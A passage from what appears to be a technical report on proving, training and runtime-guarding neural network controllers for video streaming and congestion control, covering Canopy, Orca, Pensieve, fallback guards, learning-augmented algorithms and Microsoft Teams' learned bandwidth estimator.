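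For Aurora, SpecTRA produced only one property, based on Cubic and BBR. It requires Aurora to raise or lower its sending rate, by any amount, under a wide range of conditions, so even a sender that speeds up during heavy loss would satisfy it. The property is this weak because one of Cubic and BBR so often speeds up when the other slows down that their combined behaviour rules out almost nothing. Even so, α,β-CROWN could neither prove nor refute the property within ten minutes for any of three versions of Aurora.

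### What a proof leaves out on a real link

A proof normally treats the weights and measurements as exact numbers, but a phone or server rounds at every step, so two bitrates with almost equal scores could swap ranks. Ladner and colleagues report that in the competition, a counterexample that works only within a tolerance of 0.0001 on the output still earns points but does not count as evidence against another tool's proof. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, argue that in safety-critical systems, engineers must prove the software itself correct, including its rounding. For a bitrate controller, an engineer could reduce the risk by requiring the forbidden bitrate to lose by a clear margin.

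A larger gap comes from measurements that depend on each other. For Pensieve, throughput multiplied by download time must equal the size of the chunk. A query that lets both vary freely includes impossible cases, such as a chunk that arrives at 5 Mbps over ten seconds. That chunk would be 50 megabits, but a four-second chunk at the top bitrate is only about 17. Multiplying two variables is difficult for many verifiers, so Eliyahu and colleagues fixed one of the two measurements. Zangooei and colleagues suggest narrowing the ranges whenever a counterexample is unrealistic. Someone who knows networks has to examine each counterexample before deciding whether to retrain the controller, override it or dismiss the result.

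Even with a perfect description of the inputs, a proof about Pensieve's requests would guarantee no more about playback than BBA's readable rule does. If a verifier proved that Pensieve always requests 300 kbps when the buffer holds four seconds and downloads are slow, the video would still freeze for two seconds out of every six on a 200 kbps connection.

A property about the viewer's experience has to include an assumption about the connection, as in "if the speed never falls below 0.5 Mbps, playback never stalls after the first three chunks". The verifier would need to calculate each download time and the resulting buffer level, as the simulator that Hè and colleagues used for Pensieve does for one trace at a time. It would also need a copy of the neural network for each decision. A 48-chunk video would require 48 copies with more than 18,000 hidden units in total, while whiRL took about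 an hour for eight copies.

An engineer could shorten the proof by finding a condition that every decision preserves, for example that a buffer of at least eight seconds before a request is still at least eight seconds after the download. If the verifier proves that any single decision preserves the condition, then once the condition holds, it holds for the rest of the video, whatever its length. But such a condition may be hard to find, and for a given neural network and connection it may not exist.

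Because congestion control involves several senders, proving a fairness property would require separate copies of the neural network for at least two of them, each with its own history, and a model of the queue they share. The proofs about Aurora include neither a second sender nor a shared queue, so they cannot show whether Aurora would starve another sender's connection. CCAC's proofs about heuristics model delay and loss on the path in detail, but they cover simplified versions of the algorithms. A neural network verifier instead works with every weight and represents the path by little more than a list of permitted measurements.

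## Training a controller so that its behaviour can be proved

When a verifier refutes a property, it gives the designer one input on which the neural controller fails, but little idea of how to train a better one. Chaudhary and colleagues refuted 22 of their 30 properties for the original design of Pensieve. Eliyahu and colleagues found most of Aurora's faults at every stage of training they checked, so longer training would probably not have removed them. The designer has to guess how to change the reward or the training traces, then train again and rerun the verifier.

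Adding the counterexamples to the training data is more systematic. An earlier program called Ouroboros does this, but its method for finding counterexamples works only for supervised learning, where every example has a correct answer.

Canopy runs a verifier throughout training and makes its result part of the reward. In *Canopy*, Yang and colleagues argue that earlier methods give only yes-or-no answers, which cannot steer a controller towards better behaviour. They released Canopy in 2024 as C3. They published it under its new name at EuroSys, a computer systems conference, in April 2026, according to *Publications and Related Works*, a list kept by the LDOS research project at the University of Texas.

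### Two failures in Orca

Canopy starts from Orca, the controller in which a neural network corrects the window set by Cubic. Yang and colleagues first demonstrated two faults in Orca. In one test, they added noise of at most 5% to Orca's delay readings, and it severely under-used the link. Noise of that size could change a reading of 40 milliseconds to anything from 38 to 42, an error well within what ordinary equipment might cause.

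In the other test, which had no noise, Orca kept its window below 50 packets while Cubic computed a window of more than 100. Orca's window is 2^(2a) times Cubic's, so the network's output a must have been below −0.5.

Yang and colleagues turned these observations into requirements. Queuing delay ranges from 0 to 1, and k is the number of recent intervals the neural network receives as input.

- **Long queue:** if the delay was at least 0.75 in all of the last k intervals, the window must not grow.
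- **Short queue:** if the delay was at most 0.25 in all of them, the window must not shrink.
- **Noise:** an error of up to 5% in the delay reading must not change the chosen window by more than 1%.

Cubic routinely breaks the long-queue rule because it keeps growing its window until a packet is lost. A network that adjusts Cubic's window therefore can't satisfy the rule by leaving a unchanged. If Cubic's window grows by 5%, the network has to lower a by about 0.035 just to keep the actual window the same size.

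### Calculating with ranges

Canopy checks such a rule using abstract interpretation, which runs a program on whole sets of inputs at once. Canopy represents these sets as intervals. It replaces a measurement with a lower and an upper limit, then calculates the limits of each later quantity from those of the quantities before it.

Suppose a very small controller computes a = 1 − 3·max(0, d − 0.5) from the delay d, and d may be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6:

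1. d − 0.5 lies between −0.1 and 0.1.
2. The maximum of that and zero lies between 0 and 0.1.
3. Three times the result lies between 0 and 0.3.
4. Subtracting it from 1 puts a between 0.7 and 1.0.

If the requirement allows at most 0.8, the controller exceeds it by up to 0.2. A single pass covers every delay in the range, including values that no one would have tested.

The limits in this example are exact because d appears only once. A real network uses each input in many units, and interval arithmetic doesn't account for the way those units' values change together. Suppose one unit computes d, another computes 0.9d, and the output is the first minus the second. For d between 0.4 and 0.6, the true output lies between 0.04 and 0.06. Interval arithmetic pairs the smallest value of one unit with the largest of the other and gives −0.14 to 0.24, so it can't prove that the output is never negative,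 even though this is true.

Splitting the range into pieces, as in a proof by cases, reduces the error. With five equal pieces, the calculated limits for the whole range tighten to 0.004 and 0.096, which is enough for the proof. Canopy uses five pieces during training for this reason. The calculated limits are never narrower than the true ones, so a successful proof is valid, but a failed attempt may mean only that the limits were too wide. According to *SafeAdapt* (2026), interval limits grow looser as networks get deeper, and tighter methods such as CROWN need more computation. Canopy's network has only two hidden layers, of 256 units each.

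### Turning a near miss into reward

The rules concern the window, so Canopy uses Orca's formula to convert the interval for a into an interval of window sizes. Suppose Cubic computes a window of 100 packets and the previous window was 303. An output of 0.8 would leave the window unchanged. Outputs from 0.7 to 1.0 give windows of 264 to 400 packets, a change of between −39 and +97. The long-queue rule allows only changes of zero or less, so the acceptable part of the interval runs from −39 to 0. In the 2024 version, the verifier's score is the share of the interval that is acceptable, here 39/136, or 0.29.

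Canopy then combines this score with Orca's ordinary reward:

total reward = (1 − λ) × ordinary reward + λ × verifier's score

Yang and colleagues set λ to 0.25 in their main tests. For a controller trained on the two queue rules, the verifier's score is the average of its scores for each rule.

If the ordinary reward is 0.80 and, for simplicity, only the long-queue rule counts, the total is 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.29 = 0.67. An update to the weights reduces the excess, so that a lies between 0.6 and 0.85, but lowers the ordinary reward to 0.75. The window now changes by between −73 and +22 packets. The verifier's score rises to 0.77 and the total to 0.76, so training continues in this direction. With a pass-or-fail score, both versions would have scored zero, giving totals of 0.60 and 0.56, and training would have undone the improvement.

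However, until the whole interval is acceptable, a higher score does not necessarily mean a milder worst case. A controller that always raised its window by one to five packets would score zero, while the first controller in the example scores 0.29 although it might add 97 packets. The score also stays at zero when an interval that lies entirely on the wrong side of the limit moves closer to it.

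Yang and colleagues started with a stricter problem, maximizing the ordinary reward among only the controllers that satisfy the property. Solving it properly would involve repeatedly adjusting λ and randomly mixing several controllers. They instead fixed λ and trained one controller. This makes the problem ordinary reinforcement learning, but it no longer ensures that the trained controller satisfies the property everywhere.

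### What the training achieved

Yang and colleagues trained one controller on the queue rules and another on the noise rule. Training used 256 emulated links of constant speed, from 6 to 192 Mbps. The tests used 22 traces, 18 with artificial jumps in capacity and four recorded on real networks, including American mobile networks. At every decision, the researchers divided the relevant range of delays into 50 pieces and checked each one. The results here are from the 2024 version.

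| Rule | Pieces proved for Canopy | Decisions with all 50 pieces proved | Comparison with Orca on such decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long queue | 54–69% | 50–66% | 2.2–3.6 times as many |
| Short queue | 67–75% | 62–71% | 1.8–6.5 times as many |
| Noise | Up to 68% on artificial traces, 81% on recorded ones | 44–70% | Orca below 5% |

These improvements are large but far from a guarantee. In a connection with 1,000 decisions, between 340 and 500 would lack a complete proof for the long-queue rule. Some of these probably reflect real violations, and others only loose intervals. Training against interval limits can also produce networks on which those limits are tight, so part of the lead over Orca may reflect easier analysis instead of better behaviour. Running an exact verifier on both networks could separate the two effects.

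When trained on the queue rules, Canopy's controller had a 95th-percentile queuing delay, the level exceeded only 5% of the time, that was 29–78% lower than Orca's on links whose buffer held five times the bandwidth-delay product. With a buffer of one bandwidth-delay product, it was 7–38% lower. However, on highly variable links with large buffers, Canopy used 7.5% less of the available bandwidth, because the short-queue rule applies only after the queue has nearly drained.

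On small buffers there was no such drawback. Link utilisation was 0.1–5% higher than Orca's, and packet losses were 18–30% lower. Both controllers had been trained with buffers of twice the bandwidth-delay product, so these gains came outside the training conditions. This makes sense, since holding the window back when delay is high prevents losses on a short queue.

Compared with the heuristics, Canopy had lower delay than Cubic in every group of traces and used 2–7 percentage points more of the link than Vegas. It mostly had slightly lower throughput than BBR but also lower delay, with link use at 92–98% of BBR's and delays 12–37% lower.

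In the noise test, random errors of up to 5% cut Orca's use of the link by as much as 18%, while the controller trained on the noise rule lost at most 2%. Chen and colleagues, who did not design Canopy, also found it less sensitive than Orca to wrong delay readings in their adversarial tests.

The weight λ lets a designer trade throughput for more compliance. Raising it from 0.25 to 0.5 lowered delay by a further 32% and use of the link by 8.2%. At 0.75 the reductions were 42% and 10.1%. Training with a single piece gave such loose limits that 95th-percentile delay was 88% higher than with five. Using ten pieces lowered it by 27% but left more of the link idle.

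Each piece needs its own pass through the network for each of the two queue rules, so five pieces require ten extra passes per decision. Training slowed from 29.6 rounds per second for Orca to 6.2 for Canopy. The designer has to wait longer for training, but the finished controller can run without the verifier.

Perhaps the most useful result for somebody approving controllers is that, during Orca's ordinary training, its reward rose while the verifier's score for the queue rules fell. Training on this reward led the network to break rules that most engineers would have assumed it was learning to follow.

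It is less clear how much of Canopy's lower delay comes from the proofs. The queue rules themselves favour shorter queues, while Orca's reward doesn't increase when the last part of a queue drains. A designer could also have retrained Orca with a heavier penalty for delay, but the 2024 comparison doesn't include such a controller. It therefore can't separate the benefit of checking whole ranges from the benefit of training for a different goal.

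### What a certificate covers

Each certificate applies to one decision in one connection. Canopy replaces only the delay readings with intervals. It keeps throughput, loss and the other inputs at the values just measured, and uses the previous window and the window Cubic computes at that moment. A proof at one decision therefore doesn't cover the same delays combined with a different loss rate. "69% of pieces proved" means that the proof succeeded for 69% of the delay ranges checked along these traces, and other traces could give a different figure.

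Zangooei and colleagues distinguish point properties, which concern small changes around one concrete state, from symbolic properties, which cover every state in a region. Canopy's noise rule is a point property by this definition. Checking it at thousands of recorded states is still sampling, although each check covers a small range around its state.

The queue rules also require nothing when delay is between 0.25 and 0.75, or when only some of the last k readings fall inside a range. On a link whose capacity fluctuates sharply, this may be the case much of the time.

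The rules also do not guarantee throughput. A sender whose window never changes satisfies both queue rules, because its window neither grows when the queue is long nor shrinks when it is short. If that window is 10 packets on a path that holds 670, the sender uses 1.5% of the link's capacity. Only the ordinary reward discourages this, and it does not guarantee that the trained controller will avoid it.

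For a similar reason, the certificates do not cover fairness. Suppose one sender has a window of 600 packets, a newcomer has 10, and the queue they share is long. The long-queue rule forbids both windows from growing but does not require the larger one to shrink, so the ratio can stay at 60 to 1 while every certificate holds.

When a controller's measurements are misleading, a rule can force it to make the wrong decision. Canopy, like Orca, can misclassify a move to a longer route as a long queue. A controller that always followed the long-queue rule would then not raise its window, even though the link was empty.

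The more general objection is that rules about single decisions don't cover how a controller behaves over time. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) argues that robustness from input to output is not enough, because each decision changes what the controller measures next. A window that can grow by only one packet per decision can still flood a queue after a few hundred decisions. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the 2024 version cannot handle requirements on sequences of decisions. Those requirements would need a model of how the network path responds, which generally rests on strong assumptions.

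Given these limits, *Canopy*'s claim that its method provides "worst-case reliability" is fair as a comparison with Orca on the stated rules, but an operator could not treat it as a bound on what users will experience.

### Other ways to combine training and proof

Several projects from 2026 change what the designer rewards or certifies. *BernBRS* (2026), which concerns controllers outside networking, penalizes the width of the interval that the neural network's output can span when its inputs vary slightly. The penalty needs no rule about which outputs are right, and it never favours a wider interval over a narrower one, as Canopy's score can. It is part of the loss, the quantity that training reduces directly, so the training program can calculate how each weight affects it. In Canopy, the learning algorithm only receives a number after each decision and has to find out by trial which changes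 raise it. But an interval can be narrow and still surround a bad decision, and a network with constant output would incur no penalty, so a congestion controller would still need something like the queue rules.

Further training can invalidate a controller's safety proof, so *SafeAdapt* certifies a region of weights. For example, if a controller's output is w·d, where d is between 0 and 1, and the output must not exceed 0.8, every weight w from 0 to 0.8 is safe. If a later update would move w to 0.9, the training program sets it back to 0.8. The proof still holds after any amount of further training inside the region. For a real network, the region covers thousands of weights at once, and loose interval bounds make it smaller, which leaves less room to learn.

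Chen and colleagues retrained Orca partly on adverse traces, without a verifier. Their version used more of the link than Canopy on the trace built against the original Orca, but that is only one trace, and it was chosen to suit the retraining. Still, a designer who mainly wants good performance under difficult conditions may get more from adverse traces, which test the controller and the link together over time. However, these traces can't establish how the controller would behave under delays that never occurred in them.

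Some engineers would leave the network unproved and certify only the system's final output. For the long-queue rule, one line of ordinary code could choose the smaller of the proposed window and the previous one whenever recent delays are all high. This would enforce the rule at every decision, while Canopy's training proved it at half to two-thirds of them. However, training teaches the network to perform well within the rule, whereas code that overrides the network may leave it in states it never encountered in training. Orca with this limit added would be the obvious competitor, but the 2024 tests did not include it.

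Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Closed-Loop Control for Packet Networks*, develop this idea for the equipment that manages queues inside a network. If a queue with a limit of 100 packets holds 60, and up to 50 more may arrive before the next decision, the equipment must send on or drop at least 10. Their program corrects any proposal, from a neural network or a person, that would remove fewer. Unlike Canopy's certificates, the resulting guarantee covers the queue itself, but it holds only while the assumed limits on arrivals, the current queue and the equipment's minimum service are correct.

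## Limiting the controller while it runs

An operator can also run a neural network without explaining it or proving its behavior, and use ordinary code as a guard between its decisions and the users. This approach has weaknesses. Once a guard hands control to a fallback controller, the system performs only as well as the fallback. A guard that acts only when a monitor detects a problem does nothing about failures the monitor misses. If a guard's guarantees depend on assumptions about traffic, they no longer hold when those assumptions are false.

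The simplest guard is a fixed range of permitted actions. Orca's network, for example, can change Cubic's window by at most a factor of four. Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies*, credit this layered design with preserving Cubic's convergence and predictable behaviour. But the failures that Yang and colleagues demonstrated all occurred within the permitted range. A narrower range, such as 0.8 to 1.25 times Cubic's window, would prevent the worst of them but also remove most of Orca's scope for doing better than Cubic.

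### Monitoring for unfamiliar conditions

Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a guard that lets Pensieve choose bitrates until there are signs that its decisions are unreliable, and then hands control to BBA. They chose BBA because it performs well in practice on many kinds of network. They compared three signals:

- **Novelty detection** checks whether the connection resembles the training data. Before each request, the program calculates the mean and standard deviation of the last ten throughput measurements. A one-class support vector machine, a model that learns the region containing most of the training data, then classifies the latest five such pairs (30 for synthetic traces) as familiar or unfamiliar.
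- **An agent ensemble** consists of five copies of Pensieve, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The signal is how much their probabilities for the six bitrates differ.
- **A value ensemble** consists of five networks that predict the total future reward of a single copy of Pensieve. The signal is how much their predictions differ.

For both ensembles, the program discards the two outputs furthest from the average and compares the other three. With novelty detection, BBA takes over after three "unfamiliar" results in a row. Rotman and colleagues set the ensembles' thresholds so that all three guards had the same average QoE on familiar networks, which made their results on unfamiliar networks comparable.

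The experiments used six collections of traces: Norwegian 3G, Belgian 4G and four generated from probability distributions. When the training and test traces came from the same collection, Pensieve beat BBA in all six cases, and the guarded versions scored between the two. The guard therefore reduced Pensieve's advantage even where Pensieve worked well.

The other 30 combinations paired training traces from one collection with test traces from another. Without a guard, Pensieve usually did worse than BBA and sometimes worse than a player that picks bitrates at random. All three guards improved its mean, median and worst results. Novelty detection had the best mean and the best worst result, while the value ensemble had the best single result. The agent ensemble's mean score was below that of random choice.

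Rotman and colleagues suspect that the five copies of Pensieve had learned different but equally good policies. If so, the copies would disagree even on familiar networks, and a threshold high enough to tolerate that disagreement would miss real problems. The novelty detection model also trained fastest, in under eight seconds, compared with about eight hours for each copy of Pensieve and four for each value network. All three guards needed at most about 4 milliseconds per decision, which is negligible for a video player.

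But a controller may still work well on an unfamiliar connection. Aurora did well on links far faster than any in its training, where a novelty detector would probably have switched it off. Conversely, verifiers have found bad decisions by Pensieve on inputs within their normal ranges, which a detector might not flag. This detector looks only at throughput, so it would miss a change in chunk sizes.

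### False alarms, missed alarms and repeated switching

In the earlier example, the service's learned controller scores 1.10 in 97% of sessions and 0.40 in the rest, while the heuristic scores 1.00 in every session. If a guard switches 80% of the bad sessions to the heuristic from the start, but also wrongly switches 10% of the good ones, the mean score rises only from 1.079 to 1.084, but the number of bad sessions per million falls from 30,000 to 6,000.

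Four out of five alarms would still be false. The guard would step in during 121,000 of every million sessions, and 97,000 of those would have gone better without it. If the false-alarm rate exceeded about 15%, the mean score would be lower than with no guard. An operator might accept a lower mean score to protect the worst-served viewers.

Waiting for several alarms in a row before switching makes a mistaken switch less likely. Rotman and colleagues used a test video with 240 chunks. If every check had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a guard that reacted to a single alarm would almost certainly switch during the video, while one that waited for three in a row would switch in about 3% of viewings. The real figure for three in a row would be higher, because successive checks share most of their measurements, so false alarms cluster.

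Waiting also delays the response to real problems. Suppose a player has 12 seconds of video in the buffer when the connection drops to 0.4 Mbps. Pensieve keeps requesting the 1,200 kbps version, so each chunk takes 12 seconds to arrive and sets off an alarm. The first chunk uses up the buffer, and the picture freezes for eight seconds during each of the next two. BBA takes over only after the third alarm. If it had taken over after the first, it would have requested 300 kbps chunks, which arrive in three seconds, and the video would not have frozen.

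The guard also needs a rule for returning control to Pensieve. Rotman and colleagues specify when to switch to BBA but not when to switch back. If the guard never switches back, the viewer can lose Pensieve's advantage for the rest of the video after a brief disturbance. If it switches back as soon as conditions look familiar, control may pass back and forth, and the picture quality may change each time. The usual remedy is to make the condition for returning to Pensieve stricter than the one for leaving it, or to set a minimum time between switches.

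For congestion control, the guard must also set the fallback's starting window. On a path that holds 670 packets, Cubic would leave the link almost idle at first if it started with a window of 10 packets, and would overfill the queue if it inherited a window of 2,680.

Saxena and colleagues propose a general framework for guarding learned policies in operating systems. Each guardrail combines a property to monitor with an action to take when the property fails: log the event, replace the policy, retrain it, or free resources by slowing or stopping other tasks. Their example is LinnOS, which predicts whether a flash disk will respond slowly so that a storage system can use another copy of the data instead. Once a second, the guardrail checks how often LinnOS mistakenly sends requests to a slow disk, and it turns the neural network off if the rate exceeds 5%. In their test, average delay fell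 after the guardrail acted.

This guardrail monitors results, so it leaves the network in control of unfamiliar workloads it handles well. But some requests have to go wrong before the guardrail acts. For a video player, the equivalent signal would be a stall the viewer has already experienced.

Saxena and colleagues warn that when there are several guardrails, correcting a violation of one may violate another. Suppose one guardrail lowers a sender's rate when delay is high and another raises it when the link is under-used. If the traffic moves to a longer route, delay stays high even when the queue is empty, so the two guardrails could lower and raise the rate indefinitely. Hè and colleagues derived rules from failures found by a search. These rules correct individual decisions without handing over control completely, but they cover only failures similar to the ones found.

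### Checking each action in advance

A monitor reacts to problems that have already begun. The queue-management program by Bilal and colleagues instead checks every action before the network equipment carries it out. They call the program a "certified operator", but this report calls it a "checker" because that term is clearer.

At each step, the checker calculates how many packets must leave each queue:

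minimum removal = packets in the queue + most that can arrive − queue limit

It then chooses the action closest to the proposal that meets every minimum and stays within the link's capacity. Suppose a link can send 60 packets per step and has one queue for video calls and one for downloads. A faulty controller proposes to send only downloads:

| | Video calls | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Packets in the queue | 32 | 80 |
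| Most that can arrive before the next step | 20 | 40 |
| Queue limit | 40 | 100 |
| Minimum removal | 12 | 20 |
| Proposed by the controller | 0 | 60 |
| Carried out after the check | 12 | 48 |

The checker moves 12 packets' worth of service from downloads to calls, the smallest change that meets both minimums. Even if the maximum number of packets arrives, the queues end the step at 40 and 72 packets, within their limits. Once a queue passes a set threshold, a further rule requires the checker to remove more packets from it than can arrive, so the queue shrinks.

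The guarantee depends on three assumptions. One is about the service rate, since real schedulers don't always send as many packets as they are told to. If the equipment reliably sends only 80% of what the checker orders, the checker has to order 15 packets from the calls queue to be sure that 12 are sent, which leaves 45 for downloads.

The checker also needs an upper bound on the current queue length, and measurements may arrive late. If the reading of 32 packets is three steps old, up to 60 more may have arrived since. With 12 leaving at each step, the queue may now hold 56, so the requirement becomes much stricter, with the minimum removal rising from 12 to 36.

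Finally, the checker needs a limit on arrivals. The limit can come from a contract that caps each customer's traffic, or from recent measurements, for example the 99th percentile plus a safety margin. Without the margin, arrivals would exceed the limit in about one step in 100, or ten times a second if each step lasts a millisecond. The checker records each breach only after the packets have arrived, and the guarantee does not apply to that step.

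Sometimes no safe action exists. In the example, if the link's capacity falls to 24 packets, the checker can't send the required 32. It may drop the other eight, because dropping a packet also removes it from the queue. The guarantee therefore covers the queue's length but not packet delivery. If the engineer has forbidden drops, the checker marks the step "infeasible", takes a compromise action and records the shortfall.

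The compromise minimizes the sum of two penalties, one on the total shortfall and one on the distance from the controller's proposal. Sending 12 packets from each queue would leave a total shortfall of eight, and so would sending 4 from calls and 20 from downloads. With a heavy shortfall penalty, the checker would choose the second option because it is closer to the faulty proposal. The whole shortfall would then fall on the calls, so the untrusted controller regains some influence when the link is overloaded. Engineers can reserve a minimum share of the link for a protected queue, and in tests by Bilal and colleagues this prevented a bad controller from starving delay-sensitive traffic. But their formula for infeasible steps does not include that reservation.

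Bilal and colleagues have so far tested the checker only in a Python simulation, with three sources of proposals: one that serves queues in proportion to their length, one that chooses at random, and one that deliberately starves a queue. The checker made little difference to the first two, but with the third it greatly reduced the longest delays and restored throughput. None of the three is a neural controller, and Bilal and colleagues leave tests with real Linux schedulers and network hardware for later. At one decision per millisecond, the check used about 4% of the available time for 128 queues and 34% for 512, not counting the time to produce the proposal.

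A congestion controller on a phone or server can't use the check for a distant bottleneck, because it can't see the queue or limit what other senders add. A similar check for video would be simple. The player could refuse any chunk that, at an assumed minimum download speed, might not arrive before the buffer empties. With eight seconds in the buffer and a minimum of 0.5 Mbps, a chunk can be up to 4 megabits, so the player could download the 750 kbps version, which is 3 megabits, but not the 1,200 kbps version, which is 4.8.

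This rule would prevent stalls after the first chunk as long as the assumption held. Every completed download leaves at least four seconds of video in the buffer, and a 300 kbps chunk takes only 2.4 seconds to download at the minimum speed, so a safe choice always exists. The proof takes two lines and applies to any neural network. However, the rule would reduce picture quality, because the player could not request a 4,300 kbps chunk until it had 34.4 seconds of video in the buffer, even on a connection fast enough to deliver the chunk in two seconds.

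### Guarantees that hold for any prediction

The checker limits harm but does not guarantee good performance. Theorists who study learning-augmented algorithms try to guarantee performance too, even when an algorithm relies on predictions that may be wrong. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field. The usual measure is the competitive ratio, which is the algorithm's cost divided by the lowest cost possible with full knowledge of the future. Regret is the difference between the same two costs.

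An algorithm's consistency is the ratio it guarantees when the prediction is exactly right. Its robustness is the ratio it guarantees whatever the prediction. The standard example is a skier who can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 100, without knowing how long the season will last. With no prediction, the best fixed rule guarantees a ratio of 2. Suppose the skier instead follows a forecast with moderate trust:

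- If the forecast is for at least 100 days, the skier buys on day 50, after paying 49 in rent, and spends 149 in total. If the forecast is right, the best possible cost is 100 and the ratio is 1.49. If the season ends that very day, the best possible cost is 50 and the ratio is 2.98.
- If the forecast is for fewer than 100 days, the skier rents until day 200. If the forecast is right, this costs as little as possible. If the season goes on, the skier spends 299 when 100 would have been enough, a ratio of 2.99.

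The rule therefore has a consistency of 1.5 and a robustness of 3. If the skier trusted the forecast more, the consistency could improve to 1.1, but the robustness would worsen to 11.

Networking has problems of this kind. *The Primal-Dual method for Learning Augmented Algorithms* (2020) applies the theory to the timing of acknowledgements, where a receiver balances sending fewer acknowledgements against delaying them. *Credence* (Addanki, Pacut and Schmid, 2024) applies it to data-centre switches, whose ports share one memory for waiting packets. When the memory is full, a good rule is to remove a packet from the longest queue to make room for a new one. The rule always delivers at least 59% of the packets that a perfectly informed switch would. Hardly any of these switches can remove a stored packet, so Credence predicts which arriving packets the rule would later remove and drops them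 on arrival.

The competitive ratio of Credence is at most

min(1.707η, N)

Here N is the number of ports, and η measures the prediction error, with η = 1 when every prediction is right. The limit N comes from a safeguard that does not depend on the predictions. Credence accepts every packet while the longest queue holds less than 1/N of the memory's capacity, so when it does drop a packet, at least one queue holds that much, and the packets in that queue will be delivered.

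For a switch with 64 ports, the worst-case bound guarantees only 1/64 of the best possible throughput, or 1.6%. Few prediction errors are enough to reduce the guarantee to that level. Suppose the predictor correctly expects 9,900 packets to get through and wrongly expects the same of 30 others. Using a formula from Addanki and colleagues, η is at most 1.24, so Credence delivers at least 47% of the optimum. With 160 such errors, the formula gives no upper limit on η, and the guarantee falls to 1.6%.

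The results were much better in simulations, where Addanki and colleagues reversed predictions at random and performance did not suffer until they reversed more than 1%. They also note that the proof compares algorithms on a fixed sequence of arriving packets, whereas real senders slow down and resend when a switch drops their packets.

### Why a fallback does not inherit a proof

Zhao and colleagues argue that circuit breakers, restricted action ranges and fallbacks are useful precautions, but that a controller with a proved fallback doesn't automatically have the fallback's guarantee. In their view, monitoring costs or running a proved algorithm alongside an unproved one doesn't give a system a competitive ratio unless a proof covers the combination.

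For example, a neural network might predict a long ski season and buy skis for 100 on the first day, only for the season to end that evening. Renting would have cost 1. A circuit breaker would detect the overspending only after the money was spent, and the fallback's ratio of 2 applies only to a skier who has followed the fallback from the start. A video player can have the same problem. If BBA takes over with two seconds of video in the buffer on a 0.2 Mbps connection, even its lowest bitrate causes a four-second stall, which BBA might have avoided had it been in control earlier.

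Choosing between the controllers at random doesn't solve the problem either. If the neural controller's ratio has no upper limit, the expected ratio has no upper limit even when that controller runs only 1% of sessions.

For some algorithms, the proof does cover the switch. *Asymptotically Robust Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Preemptive FIFO Buffer Management* (2026) describes a program that decides which packets to keep in a queue when some are worth more than others. It follows predictions until one of two checks fails, then switches to a baseline. With perfect predictions, neither check fails and the result is optimal. With arbitrarily bad predictions, the program still delivers at least about 58% of the best possible value on long inputs (a competitive ratio of at most √3). The proof depends on the exact rules of this queueing problem and does not carry over to Pensieve or Orca.

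Work on more general control problems needs a model of the system. *Learning-Augmented Control* (Li, 2025) presents a method that adjusts the weight given to a machine-learned prediction as its past errors become known, and proves competitive ratios under stated conditions on how the system responds. Apart from the proofs, the only evidence is from numerical simulations.

*Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (2023) comes closer to what an operator might want. It trains a policy to earn a high reward while keeping its total penalty, at every step, from exceeding that of a trusted heuristic by more than a chosen margin. For video, the penalty could be the seconds of stalling so far, and the heuristic could be BBA. The guarantee requires assumptions about the penalties, the heuristic and how the system changes from one step to the next. Applying it would also require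 knowing how long BBA would have stalled on the same connection. The player can't measure this while another controller is choosing the chunks, and Alomar and colleagues showed that replaying the measured throughput gives a biased answer.

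## Releasing a controller to users and updating it

Microsoft and Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, have both published accounts of running learned controllers for millions of users. Neither account includes a proof about the trained network. Both companies trained their controllers on logged sessions, tested them on part of their traffic, and compared the average results with those of a control group.

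### A new bandwidth estimator in Microsoft Teams

A video call can't build up a buffer of several seconds, so the sender has to keep its bitrate just below what the path can carry. In Microsoft Teams, the receiving device estimates the available bandwidth from the delay, loss and arrival rate of packets. It reports the estimate to the sender, which uses it to set the audio and video bitrates. If the estimate is too high, the picture freezes and speech breaks up. If it is too low, the picture is worse than it needs to be.

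*Human-in-the-Loop Bandwidth Estimation* (Khairy, Mittag and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft began using a neural network to estimate bandwidth. The previous estimator combined hand-written rules with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements.

The reward is based on human ratings. People rated the sound and picture of test calls from 1 to 5, and Khairy and colleagues trained models to predict those ratings. They then trained simpler models to reproduce the predictions from measurements such as jitter, resolution and frame rate. A device can run the simpler models during a real call without anyone else seeing or hearing the call. The reward is a weighted average of the predicted sound and picture scores.

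The training data were about one million traces from real Teams calls, all controlled by the old estimator. The network never controlled a call while it was learning. It learned to imitate the logged decisions, with each decision weighted by

e^(βA)

Here A is the decision's advantage, meaning how much better its predicted outcome is than the average for that situation, and β sets how strongly the advantage affects the decision's weight. With β = 1, a decision with an advantage of 1 gets 2.7 times the weight of an average one, and a decision with an advantage of −1 gets 0.37 times the weight. This weighting keeps the network close to decisions the old estimator made on real calls, which matters because the logs contain no evidence about decisions it never made.

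Khairy and colleagues first ran the network in shadow mode on a small group of users. In shadow mode, a new controller receives live measurements and makes decisions, but the old one still sets the bitrate. An operator can use this to catch crashes, slow responses and absurd outputs, but can't tell whether calls would have gone better under the new controller, because each measurement depends on the old controller's bitrate. The researchers then began a staged rollout, giving the network control of calls for gradually larger groups.

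The final test lasted two weeks and covered more than 25 million calls, assigned at random to one estimator or the other.

| Measure | Old estimator | Neural network | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of rated calls that users rated poor | 1.80% | 1.60% | −11.41% |
| Mean predicted video score (1 to 5) | 4.1700 | 4.1721 | +0.05% |
| Mean predicted audio score (1 to 5) | 4.4701 | 4.4702 | +0.00% |

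The reduction of 11.41% amounts to about two fewer poor ratings per 1,000 rated calls. Khairy and colleagues chose this measure in advance as the main one, so it is less likely to have been selected because it showed a good result. But the reduction is much less certain than the size of the trial suggests, because most calls receive no rating. If the two groups were the same size, each had only about 40,000 ratings. The p-value is 0.022, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 2% of the time. This implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 21% for the reduction.

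### The worst-served calls

Khairy and colleagues report only averages from the live test. They give no percentiles and no breakdown by network type, country or device, so a reader can't tell whether the worst calls got better or worse.

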